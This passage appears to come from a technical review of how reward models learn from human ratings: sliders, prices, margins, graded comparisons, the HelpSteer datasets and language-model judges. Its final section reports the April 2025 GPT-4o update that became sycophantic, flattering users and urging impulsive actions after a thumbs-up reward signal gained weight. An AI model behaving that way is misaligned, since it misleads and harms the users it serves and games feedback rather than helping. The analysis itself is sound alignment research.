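Wilde and colleagues compared the slider with a choice that included an "about equal" option. They simulated people with 71 different tastes in driving, each at four values of α, for a total of 284 runs of 20 questions. When the learner picked the most informative pairs, the slider raised the match between learned and true weights from 0.77 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect (the appendix gives 0.79 and 0.90). The effect on behaviour was smaller, because the learner trained on choices already found movements that achieved 97% of the best possible reward.

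They then ran two online studies in which people taught a robot to serve a drink. Each person answered ten questions of each kind. The fit in the table is the log probability that the learned model assigned to the person's next ten slider answers, so higher is better. People rated the final movement and the ease of each method from 1 to 5.

| | Slider | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fit, random pairs (18 people) | −36.2 | −51.2 |
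| Fit, informative pairs (14 people) | −28.8 | −46.0 |
| Rating of the final movement, random pairs | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Rating of the final movement, informative pairs | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Ease, first study | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Ease, second study | 3.6 | 4.6 |

The slider clearly led to better predictions, but people didn't reliably prefer the resulting movements. They found the slider harder to use and no more expressive than the choice. The predictions weren't very good either. If the logarithms are natural, a model that treated all 21 slider positions as equally likely would score about −30.

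Some of the better fit may come from learning how each person used the slider, since the learner estimated α as well as the weights. Wilde and colleagues checked this by testing on a mixture of slider answers and choices from the first study, and the slider still did better. They also concede that their user model may be inaccurate, because the best noise setting in a three-person pilot was high, at 0.35.

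Slider answers are unlikely to produce peaks in the learned reward, because no answer can go beyond 1 and a reward that is a weighted sum of features can't have an isolated peak.

### Why order isn't enough

Whitfill and Slocum proved that no algorithm can always find the model a developer would prefer if it sees only which answer is better for each prompt. Their proof needs just two language models that differ on two prompts. For example, model A might give the safer answer to a medical question, while model B gives the better-written answer to a question about grammar.

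One developer cares more about the medical question and prefers A overall, while another cares more about the grammar question and prefers B. They agree about which answer is better on each prompt, so their comparison datasets are identical. An algorithm given only the dataset must return the same model to both developers, so one of them gets the wrong model, and collecting more comparisons of this kind doesn't help.

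Despite the theorem, the order of the answers is enough to find the best model if one available model gives the best answer to every prompt. Asking people to compare whole models would also identify the best one, but Whitfill and Slocum think a person might need weeks to decide between two models.

Trade-offs between prompts seem to arise in training. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out comparisons during a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO defines an answer's implied reward as τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which follows from the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the prompts ended higher than it began.

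### Asking for a price

To find out how much an improvement matters, Whitfill and Slocum ask for a price. A labeller names the most she would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. If that amount is w, the training loss is

(R(better) − R(worse) − w)²

They prove that the policy with the highest average reward is then always the most preferred one available, under some demanding assumptions. The data must cover every prompt and every possible answer. Value must be linear in money, so that one improvement worth $5 is as good as five improvements worth $1 each. The prices must also be exact and reflect a single set of preferences, the developer's.

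Five labellers priced over 25,000 pairs of answers. Replacing the answer "#NAME?" with a proper explanation of data structures was priced at 6.34, and a more formal and informative explanation of "nuclear family" at 0.13. The labellers said that naming a price made each judgement take roughly 6 to 10% longer.

The payments were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research that found no major difference between hypothetical and real payments, but that research did not concern chatbot answers. For some of the data, labellers did not use money but stated each value relative to a reference improvement worth 1. Only one person priced each pair in the training data. On a small shared set, the labellers' agreement was about 67%.

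Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the prices contradict the Bradley-Terry model, because the distribution of prices is more peaked and has thinner tails than the model's logistic curve. This is weak evidence, because the logistic curve describes how judgements of a single pair vary and does not restrict how the differences are spread across thousands of pairs.

### Do prices lead to better models?

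In the most direct test, labellers judged answers from two models that differed on only three prompts, then said which model they preferred overall. A program chose a mixture of the two models, once using the labellers' choices and once using their prices. The mixture favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases with prices and 83.3% with choices. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, where prices gave the right answer 92% of the time and choices 33% (either answer counted as right if the labeller had no preference). This is good evidence that people's prices fit their own trade-offs, though the program adjusted only one number and trained no language model.

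The second test replaced people with a reward model. One language model trained on the exact differences between the reward model's rewards, and the other only on which reward was higher. The first gained 50% more average reward and did better after 2,000 training steps than the second did after 14,000. It gained most on the pairs with the largest differences. Real prices would probably help less, because the reward model measured every difference without error.

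The third test used the labellers' real prices to train a language model with 7 billion parameters. The first five rows of the table show how often the trained model's implied rewards ranked the better answer first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another language model, judged how important each improvement was and whether it concerned substance or style.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on prices |
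|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Improvements in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Improvements in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard, against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Prices made the model more accurate on the pairs that people would pay more for and less accurate on style. The method is meant to do this, but the drop on style was 11 percentage points. Both models' accuracy on the full set of pairs was close to chance, and both had very low win rates on Arena-Hard.

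The results also depended heavily on the KL penalty. With τ at 0.01 instead of 0.1, the model trained on prices put the better answer first 65% of the time and the one trained on choices 50%. With τ at 0.25, both did so only 34% of the time. The model trained on prices did better on the weighted measures at all three settings, so that result seems more robust than any single figure.

### One very large payment

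A price has no upper limit and the loss is a squared error, so one extreme price can have as much influence as one extreme grade. Labellers can also exaggerate freely when nobody has to pay. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that future work could give labellers a fixed budget to divide among the improvements, in which case a high price for one would leave less for the others.

They divide each labeller's prices by that person's standard deviation, so that someone who writes larger numbers for the same improvements doesn't count for more. But like standardising grades, this can erase real differences. A labeller who saw only trivial improvements ends up with the same spread as one who saw serious errors.

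Dividing by the spread also does little to correct a single extreme price. Suppose someone prices 5,000 pairs with a standard deviation of $2, but once types $400 instead of $4. The standard deviation rises to about $6. After division, the mistaken price is still about 67 standard deviations, and the correct prices shrink to a third of their proper size. The real data have thin tails, so such prices were probably rare, and a robust loss would limit their effect.

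### Demanding a larger gap

Developers can also use a few labels to record how strongly an annotator prefers one answer. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons. Annotators chose the better of two answers and marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (or unsure). The developers assigned a number to each label, so annotators didn't have to give one.

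That number is the margin m in the loss

log(1 + exp(m − d))

where d is again the winner's predicted reward minus the loser's. With m at 0, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. With m at 3, a difference of 3 still leaves a pull of 0.5, as strong as the pull from a pair that an ordinary model considers equal.

The next table shows the effect of a margin of 3 when one answer wins every comparison, with the same penalty of 0.05d² as before.

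| Unanimous comparisons | Fitted difference, no margin | Fitted difference, margin of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 7.8 |

Strength labels can create peaks too. In the earlier example, where a language model gives an answer one time in a thousand, a difference of 3.4 raises that answer's share under the best policy to about 3%, and a difference of 5.8 raises it to about 25%.

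The peaks are easier to control than those from grades or prices, because no label requires a difference larger than its margin and the pull of one comparison never exceeds 1. But a margin is a soft minimum, so it only ever pushes a difference up, whereas a price also pulls down a difference that is too large. In *Llama 2*, margins pushed the reward model's scores towards the extremes, so they tended to split into two groups.

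Margins made the helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs of clearly different answers. The final model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs in the helpfulness test and on 54.7% of the "negligibly better" ones. Annotators also agreed with one another more often when answers were clearly different. Labels for how much better an answer is therefore overlap with information the Bradley-Terry model already gets from how consistently annotators choose the same answer.

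*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the developers dropped the margin because it helped less as the data grew. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most developers keep only the direction of each preference, not its strength.

### Other uses of strength labels

With the margin loss above, a difference keeps growing slowly even after it exceeds the margin. *DesignPref* (2025), a study of designers' preferences between screen designs, instead uses a loss of max(0, m − d), with one margin for "better" and another for "much better". This loss is zero once the difference d reaches the margin m, so repeated comparisons can't raise a peak any further.

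The strength of a preference can also be used to weight the comparison. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a loss that counts a pair 1, 3 or 10 times depending on how far apart the two answers are in quality. A weight of 10 has the same effect as ten identical comparisons, which raises the difference in the table above from 1.6 to 3.4.

Weights can change which answer gets the higher reward. If 60% of people slightly prefer answer A (weight 1) and 40% strongly prefer answer B (weight 10), the best-fitting reward is 1.9 higher for B than for A. Without weights, it would be 0.4 higher for A. A developer may want this, but the result depends on the choice of 10 as the weight for a strong preference.

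If a learner needs only the order of the answers, the original distances between their scores can make that order harder to learn. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), simulated learners ranked answers more accurately when the scores behind the comparisons were evenly spaced, particularly when data were scarce. Even spacing makes close answers easier to tell apart. It also removes any large lead one answer had over the others, since scores of 3, 6, 8 and 20 become −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

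### Strength and uncertainty

People may disagree about a vague prompt even when some of them have strong preferences. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore combine the margin with a scale q for each prompt. In their main version, the loss depends on

(d − m)/q

A larger q does not change the required difference, m, but makes the loss less sensitive to small departures from it. A network predicts q from the prompt, and q is limited to values between 0.5 and 2.

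The strength labels for one prompt often aren't enough to determine q. Suppose A beats B by a margin of 1, B beats C by 1, and A beats C by 2. Three evenly spaced rewards fit these margins, so the model can stretch or shrink its rewards, keeping them evenly spaced, and change q to match without changing any of its scores. The scale can be identified only if the margins don't add up this way, for instance if A beats C by 3. Most prompts in the training data have only one pair of answers, so the network has to find patterns across prompts.

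Khorasani and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human comparisons with strength labels. They used another reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 800 prompts with those of a model trained with ordinary DPO.

| Training method | Win rate, 1 billion parameters | Win rate, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed margins | 50.6% | 54.8% |
| Margins, a scale for each prompt, and a correction for length | 61.5% | 65.3% |

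Fixed margins made almost no difference to the smaller model and helped the larger one a little, so most of the larger gain must come from the additions, which include the length correction and the learned scale. With the length correction but no learned scale, the larger model won 56.6% of the time, so the scale seems to matter. But each result comes from a single training run, and the judge was a reward model, whose scores may not match people's preferences.

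### Comparing two differences

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, avoid numbers and strength labels altogether. They argue that people don't use strength scores consistently, and ask instead which of two preferences is stronger. If a rater prefers A to B more strongly than she prefers C to D, then

R(A) − R(B) > R(C) − R(D)

The answer to one such question would settle the choice between the certain grasp and the gamble. If the rater thinks the step from decent to best is bigger than the step from poor to decent, the gamble is worth more to her. For other odds, the learner would need to ask more questions about how the steps compare.

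During training, the program uses the model's current estimate of the weaker difference as the margin for the stronger one. The margins grow as the model's rewards spread out, which could make training unstable in early versions. Chittepu and colleagues cap each margin at a fixed maximum set by the developer and calculate it from a slowly changing copy of the model. The cap limits how large a gap the method can require, even if the rater's preference is far stronger.

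They first derived the answers from scores that language models had given a large set of responses. A model with 3 billion parameters, trained on randomly chosen pairs of preferences, won 62.4% of the time against one trained with ordinary DPO, according to a separate reward model. Using the exact score differences as margins gave 61.3%, and using them as weights gave 53.7%. So training kept most of the benefit of the exact differences when it used only which of two differences was larger.

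The results also depend on which preferences the program compares. When Chittepu and colleagues had every preference appear as the stronger one equally often, the model picked the better answer in 80% of test pairs, compared with 71% for ordinary DPO. But its win rate was 57.8%, below the 62.4% it reached when preferences were paired at random. They think it got better at weak preferences and worse at strong ones.

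In a smaller test with 5,000 preferences, GPT-4.1-mini judged directly which preference in each pair was stronger. The method won 62.2% of the time, compared with 56.9% for margins based on the original scores. Neither test put these questions to people. A person would have to read four answers, often to two unrelated prompts, and might find it hard to say whether a medical correction matters more than a better poem.

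## What happens when language models are trained on scored answers?

A language model's answer can be good in one way and bad in another. In *HelpSteer* (2023), Wang, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA published 37,000 samples with separate human scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They worried that a model trained only on overall judgements might learn to prefer long answers even when they were unhelpful.

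In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), much of the same team, then collected scores from 0 to 4 for two answers to each of about 10,700 prompts. At least three annotators scored each answer. They scored the two answers to a prompt one after the other, so that a much better answer would get a much higher score. The annotators were therefore partly comparing the two answers, although the reward model received only the scores.

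### From an answer to a score

To predict scores, developers usually start with an existing language model, which turns a prompt and an answer into a long list of internal numbers. They add a final layer that multiplies each number by an adjustable weight and adds up the results. Training then adjusts the whole model to reduce the squared error in its predicted scores. Wang and colleagues gave their model five outputs, one for each kind of score.

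A reward model trained on scored answers makes predictions roughly on the annotators' scale, so a 4 for helpfulness means much the same for any prompt. Bradley-Terry training doesn't set a fixed scale, because it only compares answers to the same prompt, and adding a constant to all of that prompt's rewards doesn't change the comparisons. In one of Wang and colleagues' later models, these rewards ran from −33.5 to 2.7, and an answer with a reward of −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse. Wang and colleagues think the lack of a fixed scale makes it harder to train a policy. But some algorithms subtract the average reward of other answers to the same prompt, which removes any such constant.

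A model can also predict a probability for each step of the scale. Wang and colleagues spread each predicted score over the neighbouring steps, using a distribution centred on the score with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. They used these probabilities to train a language model to write answers with requested scores. Requesting a 2 for complexity and verbosity worked better than requesting a 4. A weighted sum of scores can't favour the middle of a scale, because a positive weight always favours higher scores and a negative weight lower ones.

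### How the weights choose the winner

Most algorithms for training a policy need a single reward for each answer. Wang and colleagues calculated it as

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

Suppose answer A scores 4 for helpfulness, 2 for correctness and 4 for coherence, while answer B scores 3, 4 and 3.

| How the program combines the scores | Reward for A | Reward for B | Winner |
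|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness alone | 4 | 3 | A |
| The three weights above | 6.0 | 6.5 | B |
| The same weights, with a helpfulness score of 4 counted as 5 | 6.65 | 6.5 | A |

In the last row, the program treats the step from 3 to 4 in helpfulness as twice as large as the other steps. The annotators' labels can't show whether that is right.

Answers like A are rare in the data, where helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94, so the exact weights matter little for most answers. They matter more once a policy is trained to maximize the reward, since it may produce unusual answers that do well on whichever score has the most weight.

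A weight's influence also depends on how much the scores vary. The standard deviation is about 1.27 for correctness but 0.65 for coherence, because nearly all the answers were coherent. A typical difference in correctness changes the reward by about 1.0, and a typical difference in coherence changes it by about 0.3, even though coherence has more than half the weight of correctness.

Wang and colleagues chose these weights because they best separated better answers from worse ones on the prompts of RewardBench, a test of reward models. No annotator had said how many points of coherence a point of correctness was worth, and people may disagree about it. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) avoids a fixed choice by defining many targets from the five scores in the same dataset and testing how well a language model can adapt to each.

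### The same answers, scored and compared

Public datasets contained scores or comparisons, but not both for the same answers, which made it hard to tell which trains better reward models. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) released graded comparisons that annotators had made alongside the HelpSteer2 scores. After scoring both answers, each annotator marked one as slightly better, better or much better than the other. Annotators could not call a pair equal, but they could reject both answers as invalid.

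The comparisons mostly agreed with the scores, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of a preference and the difference in helpfulness scores. But when two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, because the five-step scale was too coarse to record the difference.

The team kept the three most similar judgements of each pair, averaged them and rounded the result. They dropped pairs on which even those three were far apart, and pairs whose average rounded to zero. The filtering raised agreement from 0.49 to 0.88, on a measure where 1 is perfect, and the team found that reward models trained on the filtered data were more accurate. Like a robust loss, the filtering also removes emphasis that only one person expresses, such as a single "much better" alongside three judgements of "slightly better".

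The team then trained reward models with 70 billion parameters on the scores, the comparisons or both. The table shows how often each model gave the better answer the higher reward on RewardBench, averaged over four task categories.

| Training | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five scores | 92.4% |
| Regression on helpfulness alone | 93.0% |
| Bradley-Terry, direction only | 91.5% |
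| Bradley-Terry with margins | 91.5% |
| Bradley-Terry with weights | 92.7% |
| Regression on helpfulness, then Bradley-Terry with weights | 93.7% |
| The same, with extrapolation | 94.1% |

The margins and weights were 1, 2 and 3 for the three strengths of preference. For extrapolation, the team moved the final model's parameters further in the direction the Bradley-Terry stage had moved them.

Regression and the best form of Bradley-Terry training did about equally well. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between them matters less than whether training uses all the information in the judgements. For comparisons, that includes how strongly the rater preferred one answer to the other. Using that strength to weight each comparison helped, but using it as a margin did not.

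The weighted loss concentrates on pairs that the model gets badly wrong, while the margin loss keeps widening score differences that already have the right sign. Suppose an annotator called one answer much better than another, but the model scores it 3 points lower. The gradient on the score difference then has a magnitude of 2.9 under the weighted loss and 1.0 under the margin loss. If the model instead scores the better answer 3 points higher, the magnitudes are 0.14 and 0.5.

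Combining both kinds of judgement worked best, and the comparisons seem to have added information that the helpfulness scores lacked. When the team replaced the comparisons with pairs calculated from those scores, the model reached only 92.9% after the second stage of training, no better than with regression alone. When the team trained in the opposite order, with Bradley-Terry before regression, the model reached 92.2%.

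These differences are small, and a gap of 0.3 points can reflect about ten of the benchmark's 2,985 tasks. The team also used RewardBench to choose which saved version of each model to report. For the model with five scores, they also used it to choose the weights, trying 21 values for each, or about four million combinations. The model that predicted only helpfulness still did slightly better.

### From accurate rewards to better policies

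The table above measures how well reward models reproduce other judgements. It doesn't show which reward model would train the best policy, and Wang and colleagues did not train policies with the matched regression and Bradley-Terry models.

Their earlier work on HelpSteer2 had already shown that an accurate reward model may do little to improve the policy trained with it. Its regression model scored 88.8% on RewardBench, well ahead of other models trained on data with similarly permissive licences. The team then used it to train a policy with PPO. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges answers to mostly simple requests, the policy's score rose only from 32.9% to 33.2%, well within the margin of error. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods, the policy's score fell from 60% to 56%.

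In 2024 the team trained policies on the best combined reward model, and the results depended heavily on the algorithm. The team tested the policies on Arena Hard, in which a language model compares answers to 500 difficult questions with answers from GPT-4. The starting model scored 55.7. PPO raised this to 58.6, while REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that compared four answers to each prompt, raised it to 85.0. Both algorithms used the same reward model and prompts, so nobody could have predicted this difference from the reward model's score alone.

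The team also trained policies directly on the comparisons with DPO. Arena Hard scores were nearly identical whether training used only the direction of each preference (52.8), margins (52.6) or weights (52.9), so the advantage weights had on RewardBench did not appear here. Chittepu and colleagues also trained policies, and in their tests margins did clearly better than weights.

The source of the comparisons mattered more. DPO scored 52.8 when trained on the annotators' own comparisons and 47.7 when trained on pairs calculated from their helpfulness scores. On AlpacaEval, the scores were 40.4% and 32.6%. These results from trained policies are evidence that asking people to compare answers can be worth the effort even when those answers already have scores.

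### What came after HelpSteer2

The team's next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), has graded comparisons but not the five scores. It contains more than 40,000 samples from over 6,400 annotators and covers general questions, science, programming and 13 languages other than English. The team trained their standard reward models with the weighted Bradley-Terry loss. By then the best models exceeded 95% on RewardBench, so the team switched to two harder tests, RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

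They trained one reward model on the English samples and another on the multilingual ones. They then used each model, and their best reward model from 2024, to train a policy with a version of REINFORCE.

| Reward model | RM-Bench accuracy | JudgeBench accuracy | Policy's Arena Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 62.4 |
| 2024 model | 70.7% | 66.9% | 80.7 |
| English | 79.9% | 73.7% | 87.0 |
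| Multilingual | 82.4% | 69.4% | 69.8 |

The multilingual reward model was the most accurate on RM-Bench but trained the weakest of the three policies. The 2024 model was the least accurate on both tests and still trained a much better policy than the multilingual one.

Accuracy may not be the only reason for the reversal, because each policy was trained on prompts from its own reward model's dataset. Training on multilingual prompts may have made a policy less suited to Arena Hard. The two newer reward models also treated length differently. When the worse answer was longer, the English model's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 59.8%, while the multilingual model's fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. RM-Bench penalises a preference for length, but the language model that judges Arena Hard may share that preference.

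The annotators also seem to have used the strength labels differently. Preferences clustered around "better" for the English samples and around no difference for the multilingual samples, whose annotators were managed by a different company. Wang and colleagues suggest that the company managing the English annotators may have trained them to give stronger judgements, but the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, so the answers differed less in quality.

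The reason for the pattern matters because "better" counts twice as much as "slightly better" in the weighted loss. If the companies' habits explain it, one company's annotators have an unjustified extra influence on a combined reward model. A model trained on all the samples did worse than the English model on both tests. Wang and colleagues link this to the different treatment of style, but did not test whether the uneven use of the labels contributed.

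### Letting the model learn the steps

Margins and weights of 1, 2 and 3 are the developers' guesses about the distances between labels. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, propose learning the distances from the data instead. Their reward model places thresholds along the difference between two rewards, much as White and colleagues placed boundaries between classes of robot behaviour. The probability of a label is

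σ(upper threshold − d) − σ(lower threshold − d)

where d is the difference between the two rewards and σ is the sigmoid.

Suppose the thresholds for "slightly better", "better" and "much better" are 0.2, 1 and 3, with matching negative thresholds for the other answer. If d is 2, the model assigns a probability of 46% to "better", 27% to "much better" and 13% to "slightly better". The remaining 14% is split between "equal" and the labels that favour the other answer. Training adjusts the thresholds and the rewards together, so if annotators reserve "much better" for enormous improvements, its threshold can rise without anyone choosing a margin.

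A "slightly better" label sets both a lower and an upper threshold on the difference between two rewards, so it can pull them closer together, which a margin can't do. The top label, "much better", has no upper threshold, so it still pushes the difference up without limit, and there is no separate label for an exceptional answer.

The labels don't fix the overall size of the rewards either. In the example, doubling d and all the thresholds raises the probability of "better" from 46% to 76%. If every pair already lies between the right thresholds, the model can keep improving its fit by multiplying the rewards and thresholds by ever larger numbers. Afsharrad and colleagues add regularisation to prevent this. The data can therefore shape the relative spacing of the steps, but the overall size of the rewards depends partly on a setting the developer chooses.

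Afsharrad and colleagues report that reward models with learned thresholds were at least as accurate as those with fixed margins and weights on several benchmarks. On held-out comparisons, their models predicted the strength label to within one step about 85% of the time. Both results are about reward models, so they don't show that learned thresholds train better policies.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* puts the ordered categories on single answers instead of on comparisons. The reward model gives each answer a probability for every step of a rating scale, but it can learn these probabilities from comparisons. The training objective is the chance that the preferred answer lands on a higher step than the other one:

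P(A beats B) = Σ P(A gets s) × P(B gets less than s)

If answer A is equally likely to be rated 3 or 4, and answer B is equally likely to be rated 2 or 3, A has a 75% chance of getting the higher rating. That chance depends only on the order of the ratings, so it would stay the same if the top rating were called 9 instead of 4. But if a program averages the ratings to compute a reward, this change raises A's reward from 3.5 to 6. Knowing how often A is rated higher than B provides no evidence about which reward is right.

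The objective also pushes every preferred answer towards the top of the scale and every rejected one towards the bottom, so a mediocre answer can get a high rating because it beat a terrible one. To counter this, the paper labels some answers "good", "normal" or "bad", and training keeps each labelled answer's probabilities in the matching part of the scale. The labels had little effect on the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model, whose average went from 74.2% to 73.9% on four benchmarks and from 68.5% to 68.9% on the three newer ones. They may make the ratings easier to interpret. These tests did not involve training a policy.

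### When a language model gives the scores

Developers increasingly have language models score answers in place of people. The models' scores, like people's, are affected by the scale. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares scores from 12 people and six language models on three scales. Human and model scores agreed most closely on the 0 to 5 scale and least on the 0 to 10 scale.

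The people agreed nearly perfectly with one another, as did the models, so inconsistent judges don't explain the difference. The people and the models seem to have used the numbers differently, and the choice of range increased or reduced this mismatch. The best scale varied somewhat between benchmarks and judges, but it was usually 0 to 5. A developer can't assume that a finer scale will bring a model's scores closer to people's.

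Model judges may also use only part of the scale. In *MAGIC* (2025), a study of automatic essay marking, a language model's scores clustered near the middle of the scale, while human markers used all of it. Suppose people give three essays 1, 3 and 6, and a model gives them 3, 3 and 4. The best essay still comes first, but it leads the second by one point instead of three, and the two weaker essays are tied. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation before training a policy can restore the overall spread, but it can't separate essays that received the same score.

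Averaging repeated scores might break some of these ties, if the judge's answers vary. In the HelpSteer3 tests, a reward model that wrote a critique before giving a score became more accurate when Wang and colleagues averaged 32 of its scores. On JudgeBench, the accuracy of the version trained on all the samples rose from 75.1% to 78.6%. The gain may come from less noise as well as fewer ties.

All these findings concern agreement with human scores or accuracy on test comparisons. None of the three studies trained policies on scores from the same judge on different scales, which would directly test whether the scale affects their behaviour.

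### A thumbs-up with too much weight

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it trains its models on several reward signals, and that the relative weight of each signal shapes how the models behave. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

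OpenAI does not blame that signal alone. Its early assessment was that several changes, including changes to memory and the use of newer data, had each looked beneficial but may have combined to cause the problem. It believes that together they weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks this probably amplified the shift. In a post a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

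A thumbs-up doesn't show how much a user liked an answer, so no user could have created a peak with one enormous grade. But a signal with only two values can change which answer scores higher if it has enough weight. OpenAI did not publish its weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while 60% of users would give the candid answer a thumbs-up and 90% would give the flattering answer one.

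| Weight of the main signal | Weight of the thumbs | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Changing the scale of one signal has the same effect as changing its weight. If the program keeps the weights at 90% and 10% but records a thumbs-up as 4 instead of 1, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.90 to 0.87. This changes the trade-off between the signals, which multiplying the whole reward by 4 would not do.

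OpenAI's pre-release tests did not prevent the mistake. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the positive results and released the update. The user trial measured, among other things, how often people gave a thumbs-up. If people reward flattery in the moment, that measure will rise as a model becomes more sycophantic, both in training and in the test meant to catch the problem.
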